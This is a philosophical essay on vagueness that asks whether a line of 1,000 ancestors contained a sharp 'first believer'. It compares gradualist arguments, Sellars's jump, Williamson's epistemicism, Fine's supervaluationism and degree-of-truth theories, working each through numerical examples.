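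So the gradualist needs more than the fact that a mother and daughter have nearly the same genes. In many South American monkeys, for example, one gene variant from her father can let a daughter tell apart colours that look the same to her mother. An ability can also shrink from one generation to the next. If number 640 was a dull daughter of a clever mother, the line may have crossed in and out of the borderline region several times, and the first clear believer may have had a daughter who was not a clear believer.

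Dennett doesn't infer similar minds from close kinship either. In *Comment to Clatterbuck* (2018), he says human minds are uncontroversially unique in some ways, and disagrees with the primatologist Frans de Waal about this. *Dennett's Canon and Major Cognitive Transitions* (Clatterbuck 2018) quotes Dennett's rule that we should not credit an animal with comprehension if we can explain its competence without it. That rule is compatible with a gradual history, but could place the first clear cases of comprehension quite late.

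The second premise therefore has to be about abilities, and evidence about abilities is harder to get than evidence about ancestry. But the nerve cell example is a weaker objection than it seems. A new connection between seeing and remembering may carry few signals at first, or carry them unreliably. An animal that used its memories on one occasion in fifty would not obviously be a believer, and its descendants could improve on that by small steps. For the line to contain no borderline believers, the new connection would have to work well enough from the start to turn a clear non-believer into a clear believer. That could have happened, but the fact that small causes can have large effects is little reason to think it did.

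### Sellars's jump

Wilfrid Sellars (1962), in *Philosophy and the Scientific Image of Man*, gives a reason to think that there was a jump after all. To be able to think, he says, is to be able to measure one's thoughts by standards of correctness, relevance and evidence. A thought can therefore occur only within a framework of other thoughts that can support it or count against it. Such a framework can't have come together from parts that were already thoughts, because outside the framework they would not have been thoughts. Sellars finds it hard to avoid the conclusion that conceptual thinking arrived as a whole, by "a jump to a level of awareness which is irreducibly new". In his view, the paradox behind this, that there could be no human beings until they were aware of themselves as human, supports "the last stand of Special Creation". (Special Creation is the doctrine that God made human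 beings separately from the other animals.)

This is a claim about conceptual thinking and the origin of human beings. If animals can have beliefs without being able to assess them, there were believers in the line long before Sellars's jump, and his argument doesn't touch the border between them and their ancestors. If believing requires a framework of the kind he describes, the jump produced the first believers. (Davidson, who denied that dogs have beliefs, also thought that beliefs depend on one another.)

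Suppose that believing does require such a framework. Then no ancestor had only one thought, but the framework could still have developed gradually. Money depends on a framework too, since a shell isn't money unless people generally accept shells in exchange for goods. But a village can come to use shells as money over several years, as more people accept them for more things. For some of that time, it will be unclear whether the village has money, and equally unclear whether any one shell is money. In the same way, if thoughts depend on one another, a whole set of states could be borderline thoughts together.

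Sellars distinguishes the "manifest image", the framework in which people understand themselves as persons, from the "scientific image", which explains things in terms of unobservable entities. He says that the difference between human beings and their precursors is irreducible in the manifest image but reducible in the scientific image, "in a sense requiring careful analysis". Later in the same work, he compares thoughts to castling in chess, a move that we define by its role in the game and not by what the pieces are made of. If we define thoughts by their roles too, he sees no barrier in principle to identifying conceptual thinking with a brain process. This seems to leave room for gradualism, since a brain process might come to play such a role little by little.

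Even if the change was very fast, it need not have been sharp. A man who shaves his head may go from clearly not bald to clearly bald in ten minutes. A film of him at 25 frames a second would have 15,000 frames, and picking the first frame in which he is bald would be no easier than picking the first bald man in a row of 15,000. Slow changes can also be sharp. A savings account that starts empty and gains a penny a year will take 10,000 years to reach £100, but it will do so on a particular day.

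Suppose the whole framework appeared between number 611 and her daughter. The line of ancestors would contain no borderline believers, and the conclusion of the gradualist argument would be false. But "has beliefs" could still be vague, because vagueness requires only *possible* borderline cases, and a creature halfway between mother and daughter might have been one. To show that "has beliefs" has a sharp boundary, a follower of Sellars would have to show that nothing could be halfway, even briefly. This is hard to believe about the standards he mentions, because we can imagine a group of animals that correct only some of their mistakes, and whose corrections only sometimes depend on evidence. It would be unclear whether they measured anything by a standard of correctness.

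On balance, the gradualist argument makes it likely that some of our ancestors were borderline believers, and it doesn't rely on any theory of vagueness. It doesn't show how many there were or how long ago they lived. Godfrey-Smith makes a similar point about experience when he says that calling height a graded property doesn't make many more people tall. Someone can be a gradualist about belief and still think that only mammals have ever come close to having beliefs.

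The argument also leaves open what to say about Sanford's first premise. There have been believers, but not infinitely many, so by ordinary logic some believer had a mother who was not a believer. People who think the line of ancestors includes borderline cases must either explain how they can accept this conclusion without accepting a sharp first believer, or reject some of the logic that leads to the conclusion.

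## The line of ancestors in classical logic: epistemicism and supervaluationism

Every ancestor in the line has a number, so simple arithmetic shows that one of them is the first believer. Number 1,000 has beliefs, so at least one number in the line belongs to a believer. Any collection of positive whole numbers with at least one member has a smallest member (the *least number principle*). Let m be the smallest number that belongs to a believer. Number 1 has no beliefs, so m is greater than 1, and number m has a mother in the line, number m − 1. The mother has no beliefs, because otherwise m would not be the smallest. So number m is a believer whose mother is not.

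This argument assumes the *law of excluded middle*, according to which each ancestor either has beliefs or doesn't, but it doesn't use the tolerance premise or depend on what beliefs are. To see where it uses excluded middle, we can look for the first believer one ancestor at a time. Either number 2 has beliefs or she doesn't. If she does, she is the first. If she doesn't, we go on to number 3, and the search ends at number 1,000 at the latest. Without that law, the search could get stuck at an ancestor for whom we can't assume that she either has beliefs or doesn't.

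Intuitionists, who began as critics of ordinary logic in mathematics, block the argument at this step. *Intuitionism and the Sorites Paradox* (2021) explains that they don't rely on excluded middle where nothing guarantees that we could decide every case, and suggests treating vague words similarly. Intuitionists also don't accept that "it is false that there was no first believer" implies "there was a first believer", so they can reject the tolerance premise without accepting a cutoff.

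Epistemicists and supervaluationists accept the argument and its conclusion. Epistemicists think that one particular ancestor was the first believer and that nobody can find out which. Supervaluationists think it is true that there was a first believer, but not true of any particular ancestor that she was the first. For simplicity, suppose that everyone in the line after the first believer is also a believer.

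### A first believer nobody can identify

In *The Epistemic Conception of Vagueness*, Wright (1995), a critic of epistemicism, describes it as the view that what we call vagueness is only ignorance of where a sharp line falls. Timothy Williamson, its best-known defender, holds that there is a grain of sand whose removal turns a heap into something that isn't a heap. On this view, "number k has beliefs" is either true or false for every k from 1 to 1,000.

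Epistemicists can keep all of ordinary logic, but they have to explain why no amount of counting or testing could show us where the line is.

Williamson's explanation is that knowledge needs a margin for error. Suppose a woman can judge a tree's height by eye to within a metre. If she judges that a tree is at least 15 metres tall and it is 15.1 metres, she is right only by luck, because she would have made the same judgement about a slightly shorter tree. If the tree is 18 metres tall, she can know that it is at least 15.

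Suppose that the first believer was number 512 and that the margin is 20 ancestors. Someone can then know that an ancestor has beliefs only if everyone within 20 places of her in the line also has beliefs. Number 540 meets this condition, because the earliest ancestor within 20 places of her, number 520, has beliefs. Number 520 does not meet it, because number 511 is within 20 places of her and has no beliefs. So nobody can know that number 520 has beliefs, although she does. The first ancestor who meets the condition is number 532, since 532 − 20 = 512. Likewise, the last ancestor whom anyone can know to have no beliefs is number 491, since 491 + 20 = 511.

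| Ancestors | What is true of them | Does the margin allow anyone to know it? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 491 | They have no beliefs | Yes |
| 492 to 511 | They have no beliefs | No |
| 512 to 531 | They have beliefs | No |
| 532 to 1,000 | They have beliefs | Yes |

So nobody can know whether 40 of the ancestors have beliefs. Nobody can know that number 512 was the first believer either, since this implies that number 512 has beliefs. But someone could know that there was a first believer, and that her number was from 492 to 532.

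The margin also helps explain why the tolerance premise seems true. If we *know* that an ancestor has beliefs, then her mother has beliefs too. This principle is easy to confuse with the tolerance premise, but it doesn't lead to a paradox. If we know that number 532 has beliefs, we can conclude that number 531 has them. But we can't repeat the step, because the principle applies to number 531 only if we know that *she* has beliefs, and the margin rules that out.

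If we knew that 532 was the lowest number we could know to be a believer, we could subtract 20 and identify the first believer. Epistemicists say we can't do that, so there must also be a limit on what we can know about our own knowledge. If the same margin applies again, someone can know that she knows that an ancestor has beliefs only from number 552 onwards, and each further "knows that she knows" adds another 20. An epistemicist can therefore understand higher-order vagueness as ignorance about the limits of our ignorance. With these numbers, 24 layers of knowledge reach number 992, and 25 would need an ancestor numbered 1,012, so nobody could know 25 times over that even the living woman has beliefs. That sounds odd, but it is hard to say what knowing something 25 times over would add to simply knowing it.

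### How a small change in usage could make us wrong

The tree might easily have been a little shorter. But if we know everything about number 520's brain and behaviour, we are in no danger of making a mistake about those. Williamson says in *Reply to Yli-Vakkuri* that the risk of error then comes from the words. If people had used "bald" very slightly differently, "Jack is bald" would have meant that Jack is bald*, where being bald* is slightly more demanding than being bald. Jack might be bald without being bald*, and native speakers would not have noticed the difference.

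In the same way, if people had been slightly stricter in using "has beliefs", the words might have applied only from number 525 onwards. Someone who says "number 520 has beliefs" is right, but she could easily have said the same words just as confidently and been wrong. The margin of 20 means that small, unnoticeable differences in usage could have moved the cutoff anywhere from 492 to 532.

Some philosophers accept sharp cutoffs but doubt this explanation. *Epistemicism about vagueness and meta-linguistic safety* (Magidor and Kearns 2008) assumes for most of its length that Williamson is right about the cutoffs, but argues that he hasn't explained why we can't know them. Juhani Yli-Vakkuri constructs a sentence that seems to be a counterexample. Let U be a complete and precise description of how people actually use "has beliefs", and take the sentence "If U, then number 512 has beliefs".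 If usage had been different, U would have been false, which in logic normally makes an "if … then" sentence true. If usage had been the same, the sentence would have had its actual meaning and been true. So we couldn't easily have been wrong in saying it, yet we don't seem able to know it.

Williamson accepts that the simple version of his account fails for this sentence, and he explains in two steps why the sentence is borderline. Since U is precise, the whole sentence is borderline only because "number 512 has beliefs" is borderline, and a small change in usage could have made that part false. The reply seems reasonable, but it makes the account less straightforward than the example of the tree suggests.

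### What could put the line at 512?

Most people's objection to epistemicism is simpler. Nobody decided that "has beliefs" should apply to number 512 and not to her mother, so how did it come to? LSE's *Thinking precisely about vagueness* (2014), an interview with the philosopher Anna Mahtani, gives an especially awkward example. Suppose we invent the word "sprinkle" for a small quantity of water. According to epistemicism, a single drop turns a sprinkle into something that isn't one, and we can't know which drop, even though we invented the word.

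Williamson replies that the cutoff depends on how all of us use "has beliefs", in a way too complicated for anyone to work out. If two communities used the phrase in exactly the same way and the same surroundings, it would have the same cutoff for both. He adds that no theory of meaning lets us calculate what a word means from facts about its use, so it is unfair to demand this of epistemicists alone. In *What makes it a heap?*, Williamson (1996) argues that one of the deepest sources of resistance to hidden cutoffs is the idea that we could work out every truth from the truths in some favoured language. If we give up that idea, we can't infer that there is no first believer just because we couldn't identify her from a complete description of the ancestors' brains.

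But other theories don't need usage to settle as much as epistemicism does. Suppose that people are exactly as inclined to say that number 512 has beliefs as to say that she hasn't. Williamson treats falsehood as the default in such ties, so if nothing makes "number 512 has beliefs" true, it is false. This result seems to depend on which words we happen to have. If English had a simple word "blank" for things without beliefs, people would be equally divided over whether number 512 was blank. By the same rule, "number 512 is blank" would be false, and so she would have beliefs. The two sentences can't both be false if "blank" just means "without beliefs", so an epistemicist needs a further reason to apply the default to one word and not the other.

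The environment may help settle what a word refers to when usage alone can't. People used the word "water" long before they knew any chemistry, but many philosophers think it referred to H₂O all along, because that was what the stuff in rivers and wells had in common. "Water" is a *natural kind* term, meaning that it picks out a category that exists in nature whether or not anyone has a word for it. If "belief" is also a natural kind term, something that all clear believers share could fix where the line falls. For example, scientists might discover that people, dogs and crows all have a mechanism that stores information from any of the senses and makes it available for any action. If everything else we want to explain about belief depended on this mechanism, the first ancestor to have it would be a good candidate for the first believer.

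This would make a sharp cutoff less mysterious, but also less like the ones epistemicists usually defend, because a biologist could in principle find it. The cutoff might also not be perfectly sharp. Williamson says that it is slightly vague when furze, a spiny shrub, first evolved, although "furze" is a natural kind term. If the mechanism developed gradually, it could be just as vague when our ancestors first had it.

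"Belief" also may not work like "water". Suppose octopuses turned out to behave just as flexibly as crows but through a different mechanism. We would probably say that belief can have more than one mechanism, not that octopuses merely seem to have beliefs. If so, we care more about what beliefs do than about what they are made of, and several mechanisms could play that role well enough. The natural kind proposal may still be right, but it needs a discovery nobody has made, and until someone makes it, an epistemicist has to rely mostly on usage.

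Some philosophers also question whether ignorance is the right word for our attitude to borderline cases. Dorr, in *Vagueness Without Ignorance*, points out that we are reluctant to say whether there is intelligent life elsewhere in the galaxy because we don't know. We are also reluctant to say whether a glass that is two-thirds full is "pretty full", but Dorr thinks that someone who knew all the relevant facts would be just as reluctant. Similarly, Hartry Field denies that a rational man can be afraid that he has just passed the exact point at which he became old.

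An epistemicist can answer with an argument about betting. Suppose someone is certain, for each ancestor from number 2 to number 1,000, that she was not the first believer. He should be happy to give away 999 tickets, one for each ancestor, that pay £1 if that ancestor was the first. But if there was a first believer, he will owe somebody £1, even if nobody can say whom. So he ought to give each ancestor in the unclear region at least a small chance of being the first. The argument works only if exactly one ticket wins, and many of Field's readers will doubt that any particular ticket wins.

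### True on every sharpening

Supervaluationists agree that usage can't settle the question between number 512 and her neighbours, and they conclude that nothing settles it. Fine (1975), in *Vagueness, Truth and Logic*, calls vagueness a deficiency of meaning and illustrates it with a made-up word. A number is "nice" if it is greater than 15 and not nice if it is less than 13. Nothing we could discover about 14 would tell us whether it is nice, because the rules for the word are incomplete. We could complete them in different ways without changing what they already settle.

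A *sharpening* of a word is a way of making it completely precise. The thousand ancestors form 2¹⁰⁰⁰ different sets, each with perfectly definite members, and each sharpening of "has beliefs" picks one of these sets as the set of believers. Almost all of them are hopeless, such as the set of odd-numbered ancestors. Suppose that the acceptable sharpenings are the ones that put the first believer at 401, or at 402, and so on up to 600. That makes 200 acceptable sharpenings. On a sharpening with its cutoff at c, number k has beliefs if and only if k is at least c. The supervaluationist's definitions are then:

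- a sentence is true if it is true on every acceptable sharpening;
- it is false if it is false on every acceptable sharpening;
- otherwise it is neither true nor false.

| Sentence | Cutoffs on which it is true | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Number 300 has beliefs | None | False |
| Number 500 has beliefs | 401 to 500 | Neither |
| Number 700 has beliefs | All 200 | True |
| Number 500 was the first believer | 500 only | Neither |
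| There was a first believer | All 200 | True |

Number 300 comes before every acceptable cutoff, so she determinately has no beliefs, and number 700 comes after all of them, so she determinately has some. Number 500 has beliefs on half the sharpenings, so she is a borderline case. Supervaluationists don't measure truth by counting sharpenings, so it isn't half-true that she has beliefs. The borderline cases run from number 401, who has beliefs only if the cutoff is 401, to number 599, who has them unless the cutoff is 600.

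"There was a first believer" is true because each sharpening has one. It is number 401 if the cutoff is 401, number 402 if the cutoff is 402, and so on, but no single ancestor is first on all 200 sharpenings. Let F(k) mean "number k was the first believer", and let D mean "determinately". Then D∃k F(k) is true, because it is determinate that somebody was first, but ∃k D F(k) is false, because no particular ancestor was determinately first.

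This also gives supervaluationists an answer to the sorites argument. The tolerance premise is false on every sharpening, so it is false. But we can't truly say of any particular mother and daughter that the daughter had beliefs and the mother had none, because the pair that falsifies the premise differs from one sharpening to the next. Fine suggests that this is partly why we find the premise tempting. He also thinks that part of the temptation has nothing to do with vagueness. Enough straws do break a camel's back, yet it sounds right to say that if some number of straws doesn't break it, one more won't either.

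*Can Vagueness Cut Out at Any Order* contrasts supervaluationism with Williamson's view. Williamson thinks that exactly one sharp interpretation of our language is correct, and that our use of the language determines which. A supervaluationist can describe the same 200 cutoffs but denies that any of them is the correct one.

### Connections between vague words

Fine has a further argument for considering all the sharpenings together. Suppose a blob of colour is borderline between pink and red, and also borderline small. "The blob is pink and small" is neither true nor false. But "the blob is pink and red" is false, because the two colour words exclude each other however we sharpen them. So we can't work out whether an "and" sentence is false just from the fact that both its parts are borderline. We also need to know how the parts are related, and Fine calls relations like the one between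 "pink" and "red" *penumbral connections*.

"Has beliefs" is connected in this way to other words. Suppose number 500 gave an alarm call when there was no danger, and frightened a rival away from some food. It may be unclear both whether she lied and whether she had any beliefs. But if lying requires saying something that one believes to be false, "if she lied, she had beliefs" is true, because any sharpening that counts her as a liar must also count her as a believer. For the same reason, "whatever lies has beliefs" is true on every sharpening, and so is "whatever knows something has beliefs", if knowing something requires believing it.

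Other connections follow from the order of the line. If number 480 had beliefs, then so did number 500, assuming that number 500 was at least as capable in every relevant way. We can be sure of this even though we can't be sure whether either of them had beliefs. Someone who claims that number 480 had beliefs but number 500 didn't has made a mistake, not just put the boundary in an unusual place.

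### Which sharpenings are acceptable?

The range from 401 to 600 was only a supposition. Philosophers disagree about what belief is, and their theories put the border in very different places. A theory that requires only some learning and an integrated set of inner representations might put every acceptable cutoff between 201 and 300. Davidson, who denied that dogs have beliefs, would put the cutoffs much nearer the living woman, perhaps between 951 and 990. Should a supervaluationist count all of these cutoffs as acceptable?

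If she did, every ancestor from number 201 to number 989 would be a borderline believer, and Davidson's disagreement with people who think that dogs have beliefs would be like a disagreement over whether 14 is nice. But Davidson gave arguments for his view, and if they are bad arguments, a cutoff at 960 is a mistake about belief, not an acceptable way of sharpening our word. Being unsure which of the two theories is right doesn't make number 700 a borderline case either, since she isn't one on either theory.

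A sharpening must give the right answers about clear cases, preserve belief's connections to lying, knowledge and so on, and draw the line somewhere that the best account of belief leaves open. Agreeing with what some philosopher says about belief is not enough. We may be very unsure which sharpenings meet these conditions. That makes it hard to know which ancestors were borderline cases, but it isn't an objection to the supervaluationist's definition of a borderline case.

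Arguments may not always decide between rival accounts, though. Quine thought that any language has many translation manuals that disagree with one another but fit the evidence equally well, and that nothing makes one of them correct. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that he applied this to a speaker's own language too. In John Locke's story, a prince and a cobbler wake up with each other's memories, and philosophers disagree about whether the person in the cobbler's body is now the prince or the cobbler. Quine's view implies that the question has no definite answer, because nobody had to decide what "same person" meant for such a case. The same could be true of "has beliefs" if two accounts agree about people and familiar animals, work equally well as theories, and disagree about number 500. Both accounts' cutoffs would then be acceptable.

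Davidson compared rival interpretations of a person's beliefs to the Fahrenheit and Celsius scales, which give different numbers for the same temperature. Dennett went further and allowed that two interpreters could ascribe quite different beliefs to the same person, with no deeper fact about which of them was right.

This kind of indeterminacy makes an ancestor a borderline believer only if some of the equally good interpretations give her no beliefs at all. They might instead all give her some beliefs but disagree about which, as with the dog barking up the tree. For number 620, one interpreter might explain everything she does by her beliefs about where food is, and another by a list of habits triggered by smells and places. Perhaps neither explanation is better. For a person, the list of habits would be worse, because it would be enormous and would miss patterns that talk of belief captures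 easily.

A tie for the best interpretation would be a second source of indeterminacy, because it could remain even if "has beliefs" were perfectly precise. We could define a believer as anything to which the best interpretation ascribes at least one belief, and two interpretations might still tie. A supervaluationist can deal with this by considering every combination of an acceptable cutoff and an acceptable interpretation. Number 620 comes after all 200 cutoffs if we interpret her as having beliefs about food, but she may fall short of them if we explain her behaviour by habits. If she does, it is neither true nor false that she has beliefs. Rival interpretations can therefore widen the borderline region, but only where they really are tied for best.

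### Truth without a true instance

The most common complaint about supervaluationism is that it is dishonest to say that there was a first believer but that nobody in particular was the first. When we say that somebody stole the bicycle, we mean that some particular person did, whether or not we know who. Critics think "somebody was the first believer" should be understood the same way.

Fine replies that "or" already behaves in the same way, and gives an ambiguous sentence as an example. Suppose John has gone to the river to fish, and someone says "John went to the bank or he didn't". This is true whether "bank" means a riverbank or a place that keeps money. But neither half is true on both meanings, so we shouldn't assert either half without saying which kind of bank we mean. In the same way, "number 500 has beliefs or she doesn't" is true however we sharpen "has beliefs", though neither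 half is. "There was a first believer" is like an "or" sentence with 200 parts.

Vagueness is only partly like ambiguity. Critics point out that logicians normally require us to choose a meaning before we call a sentence true, and ask why a sentence that would be true once we had chosen should count as true already. Fine thinks we understand the possible meanings of a vague sentence differently from those of an ambiguous one. He compares an ambiguous sentence to several pictures printed on top of each other, and a vague one to an unfinished picture with notes in the margin about how to complete it. We learn one meaning for "has beliefs" rather than 200, and that meaning includes the ways it could be made more precise.

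This makes the supervaluationist's position coherent. Supervaluationists keep all the truths of ordinary logic, but they have to restrict some of its rules once they start using the word "determinately". Normally, if one sentence implies another, the denial of the second implies the denial of the first. For supervaluationists, "number 500 has beliefs" implies "number 500 determinately has beliefs", because if the first is true on every sharpening, so is the second. But number 500 doesn't determinately have beliefs, and they can't conclude from this that she has none.

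Supervaluationists also have trouble with the principle that "number 500 has beliefs" is true if and only if number 500 has beliefs. Together with excluded middle, this principle would imply that the sentence is either true or false. Iacona, in *Saying More (or Less) Than One Thing*, reports Williamson's argument that we have to give up either ordinary logic or this principle about truth, or else accept that vagueness is a kind of ignorance, but thinks there is a way to avoid all three. Supervaluationists usually give up the principle and say instead that each half follows from the other. Keefe admits that some results of supervaluationism are odd, but thinks we should accept them because the theory does better overall than its rivals.

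The claim that there was a first believer seems to describe an event in some particular generation, but according to supervaluationism it can be true without any such event. This may not be a serious problem in the case of belief, because most people don't want to say that such an event happened. They arrive at the first believer by logic and find the result hard to accept, and supervaluationism lets them keep the logic without looking for the event.

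### Is "acceptable" vague?

If 401 is an acceptable cutoff, it is hard to believe that 400 isn't. Varzi points out that this starts a new sorites. If we could make a vague word precise by drawing the line in one place, it seems we could always do so by drawing it one step further along. We could repeat this reasoning to show that 300 is an acceptable cutoff, and then that 2 is.

The usual reply is that "acceptable sharpening" is itself vague, so the range of acceptable cutoffs is not sharp either. Fine shows how to apply the same method again, by considering every acceptable range of cutoffs instead of just one. Suppose these ranges include 401 to 600 and 391 to 610. Number 605 determinately has beliefs on the first range, because she comes after all its cutoffs, but she is a borderline case on the second. So it is borderline whether she is borderline. We can then ask which *sets* of ranges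 are acceptable, and so on, though Fine suspects that our intuitions run out after two or three rounds.

Critics reply that a theory can't explain vagueness by using another vague word. If "acceptable" is vague, so is "true on every acceptable sharpening", and a supervaluationist who defines truth this way can't always say whether a sentence is true, false or neither. This is a serious objection to supervaluationism as an account of what vagueness is. Epistemicists have an advantage here, because they need only one cutoff and can explain all the higher levels of vagueness by our ignorance.

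The objection weakens the argument about the ancestors much less. "There was a first believer" is true on every cutoff from 2 to 1,000, so it remains true whichever cutoffs are acceptable. Number 1,000 has beliefs on all of them and number 1 on none. If the range of acceptable cutoffs is vague, that affects only the ancestors near its ends, such as number 605, and it would be surprising if the theory implied a definite answer about her when nobody can give one.

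## The line of ancestors with degrees of truth

Supervaluationists think "has beliefs" is neither true nor false of number 401, and they think the same of number 599, although number 599 is almost a clear believer and number 401 is almost a clear non-believer. Degree theorists want to keep this difference. They think that truth comes in degrees, from 0 for completely false to 1 for completely true, and that "has beliefs" gradually becomes truer of the ancestors as we approach the living woman. *Vagueness and Degrees of Truth* (Smith 2008) defends a theory of this kind.

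Suppose "number n has beliefs" has the following degree of truth:

- 0 if n is 400 or less;
- (n − 400)/200 if n is between 400 and 600;
- 1 if n is 600 or more.

So "number 450 has beliefs" is true to degree 0.25, "number 500 has beliefs" to degree 0.5 and "number 599 has beliefs" to degree 0.995. Each figure equals the fraction of the supervaluationist's 200 sharpenings on which that ancestor has beliefs, although degree theorists needn't arrive at it that way.

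### Losing truth one step at a time

Schiffer used Łukasiewicz's rules for partial belief, but many degree theorists use them for truth:

| Sentence | Degree of truth |
|---|---|
| Not A | 1 minus the degree of A |
| A and B | The lower of the two degrees |
| A or B | The higher of the two degrees |
| If A, then B | 1 if B is at least as true as A; otherwise 1 minus the difference between them |

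In the sentence "if number 501 has beliefs, then number 500 has beliefs", the first part is true to degree 0.505 and the second to degree 0.5, so the whole sentence is true to degree 1 − 0.005 = 0.995. It isn't quite true, but it is very hard to distinguish from a fully true sentence.

The sorites argument from the living woman back to number 1 uses 999 sentences like this. The 400 that lead from number 1,000 to number 600 are completely true, and so are the 399 that lead from number 400 to number 1. Each of the 200 in between is true to degree 0.995. "Number 600 has beliefs" is true to degree 1, and the degree falls by 0.005 with each step back to number 400, so it is 0.5 at number 500 and 0 at number 400. The argument goes from a complete truth to a complete falsehood, although none of its premises is less than 99.5 per cent true.

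Degree theorists disagree about whether this makes the argument invalid. If validity only requires that completely true premises lead to a completely true conclusion, the argument is valid, but some of its premises aren't completely true. Kenton Machina required the conclusion to be at least as true as the least true premise. By that standard even one step is invalid, because "number 501 has beliefs" has degree 0.505, the conditional has degree 0.995, and "number 500 has beliefs" has degree 0.5. Keefe (2021), in *Prefaces, Sorites and Guides to Reasoning*, reports Dorothy Edgington's complaint that both answers leave us "inferentially impotent in the presence of vagueness". Under Machina's definition we lose *modus ponens*, and under the other we keep it but learn nothing about what follows from premises that are only nearly true.

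A more useful rule is that the conclusion of a step can't fall short of complete truth by more than the sum of its premises' shortfalls. One step adds at most 0.005, which hardly ever matters, but over 200 steps the shortfalls can add up to 1, so the final conclusion can be completely false. Keefe points out that the short version of the argument is harder to treat this way. Degree theorists usually make a general claim as true as its least true instance, so the tolerance premise also has degree 0.995, and an argument with just two premises, both almost completely true, has a completely false conclusion. A degree theorist could reply that the argument uses the tolerance premise 200 times in the middle of the line, and that we must count its shortfall each time. That seems right, but it means that we can't judge how risky an argument is from its premises alone.

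### What the 0.5 measures

The 0.5 for number 500 is a degree of truth, not the probability that she has beliefs. Suppose someone digs up a jawbone that is equally likely to have come from number 300 or number 700. The probability that its owner had beliefs is 0.5, because number 300 clearly had none and number 700 clearly had some. But "its owner had beliefs" is either completely true or completely false, and we could find out which by dating the bone more accurately. If we knew that the bone came from number 500, and knew everything about her brain and behaviour, the degree of truth would still be 0.5.

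The figure also doesn't measure how confident number 500 is, since she may run straight to her buried food without hesitation. It doesn't measure how capable she is either, because "has beliefs" is true to degree 1 of both number 700 and the living woman, although the woman can do far more.

Smith does connect degrees of truth to confidence. He proposes that someone's degree of belief in a sentence is its *expected* degree of truth, the average of its possible degrees of truth weighted by how likely she thinks each one is. If she thinks the jawbone has a 0.8 probability of being number 480's and a 0.2 probability of being number 550's, her degree of belief that its owner had beliefs is 0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.75 = 0.47. Keefe objects that any two people who know all the facts about number 500 would then be equally confident that she has beliefs. In reality, one of them may apply the word more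 generously. In *Nicholas JJ Smith*, a review of Smith's book, Williams (2011) takes the proposal to be about *rational* degrees of belief. It then survives the objection better, but only if there is a correct degree of truth for both people to aim at.

### Half-true contradictions

According to Łukasiewicz's rules, "number 500 has beliefs and she doesn't" is true to degree 0.5, though most people would say that a contradiction is just false. As with the heights of Tim and Tek, the degrees also don't reflect how sentences are related, so "number 480 has beliefs but number 500 doesn't" has degree 0.4. The rules also make hedging pointless, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes. If I'm unwilling to call a man tall and unwilling to call him average, I can still safely say that he is one or the other, but under the rule for "or" this is only as true as the truer of the two claims.

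A degree theorist might point out that people do say "she does and she doesn't" about borderline cases. But they often mean that she does in one way and doesn't in another, which isn't a contradiction. For example, an ancestor might remember things the way believers do but not reason the way they do.

Smith accepts half-true contradictions and tries to make them harmless. As Williams explains, Smith counts a sentence as good enough to assert if its degree is at least 0.5, and good enough to reason from only if its degree is above 0.5. An argument is valid if, whenever its premises are good enough to reason from, its conclusion is good enough to assert. "A or not A" never falls below 0.5 and "A and not A" never rises above it, so the arguments that are valid in ordinary logic remain valid. Smith also reads "if A, then B" as "not both A and not B". That gives "if number 501 has beliefs, then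 number 500 has beliefs" a degree of only 0.5, so the sorites argument can't use it as a premise to reason from.

Smith can therefore no longer say that we find that premise convincing because it is nearly true. Williams raises another worry. If we know that "number 500 has beliefs" is exactly half-true, then on Smith's account of confidence we should be 0.5 confident that she has beliefs or doesn't, and also 0.5 confident that she has them and doesn't. Under ordinary logic, we should accept the first completely and reject the second. Williams concludes that Smith has kept the rules of ordinary logic but lost their connection to what we should believe, and he still finds half-true contradictions implausible.

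Edgington avoids them by using different rules. She gives each sentence a *verity*, which is how close it is to clear truth. Verities obey the laws of probability but aren't probabilities. The verity of "A and B" is the verity of A multiplied by the verity B would have if we decided to count A as definitely true. If we decided to count number 480 as a believer, we would have to count number 500 as one too, so "number 480 has beliefs but number 500 doesn't" has verity 0.4 × 0 = 0. Contradictions also have verity 0, and "number 500 has beliefs or she doesn't" has verity 1.

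Edgington can still explain how the long argument fails. "Number 501 has beliefs and number 500 doesn't" has verity 0.505 − 0.5 = 0.005, so its denial has verity 0.995. She shows that the conclusion of a valid argument can't fall short of verity 1 by more than the total shortfall of its premises. 200 premises that each fall short by 0.005 have a total shortfall of 1, so the conclusion can be clearly false.

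But the tolerance premise now has verity 0. It could fail at any of 200 steps, and failure at each has verity 0.005. Since it can fail at only one of them, these verities add up to 1. Keefe thinks this makes the theory much less appealing. A careful author who believes every claim in her book doubts that they are all true, but people who accept each step in a sorites series usually also accept the general premise. If that premise seems true but has verity 0, then seeming true is a poor guide to being nearly true. Edgington answers that the individual steps are basic and that we should understand the general premise through them. This doesn't seem to describe how people think about the ancestors. Nobody has a separate opinion about number 237 and her mother. We accept each step for a general reason, which is that we think one generation is too little to make a difference.

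Edgington also denies that verities are new truth values, and suggests that her theory and the ordinary division into true and false are two descriptions of the same thing. *Verities and truth-values* argues that they can't both be right, because ordinary semantics conflicts with plausible principles about how the two should fit together. Keefe asks why, if verities aren't degrees of truth, losing verity step by step should make the conclusion *false*.

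### Exact numbers and returning lines

It seems absurd to say that "number 487 has beliefs" is true to degree 0.435 rather than 0.436. *The problem of artificial precision in theories of vagueness* (2013) traces the name of this objection, "artificial precision", to Susan Haack's 1979 article about fuzzy logic, the family of logics that use degrees of truth. Fermüller (2010), in *Vagueness and Degrees of Truth*, a review of Smith's book, gives the example of Peter, a rather nice man. Nobody who calls him that means that he is nice to degree 0.873.

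The figures also bring back sharp lines. Number 400 is the last ancestor of whom "has beliefs" is completely false, and number 600 is the first of whom it is completely true. There are another 198 lines between these two, because the degree rises by 0.005 at every step from number 401 to number 599. Mark Sainsbury says of such theories that "you do not improve a bad idea by iterating it". The Stanford Encyclopedia suggests a possible reply. A straight line is a bad model of a circle and a triangle is not much better, but polygons with more and more sides get very close. The encyclopedia adds that this doesn't show that a circle *is* a polygon, and in the same way a row of 201 values might be a good model of "has beliefs" without our words really having those values.

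Smith replies by separating two complaints about sharp lines, which Fermüller, following him, calls the *jolt problem* and the *location problem*. A theory has the jolt problem if a tiny difference between mother and daughter changes a claim from completely false to completely true. Degrees of truth solve this problem, because neighbours differ in degree of truth by at most 0.005. On Smith's definition, roughly, a word is vague if things that are very similar in the relevant respects are always very similar in how true it is to apply the word to them. The tolerance premise is wrong because it requires them to be exactly alike in truth. Since the difference is usually negligible, we act as if the premise were true. An epistemicist would reject the definition, because she thinks that two sentences are either equally true or as different in truth as they could be.

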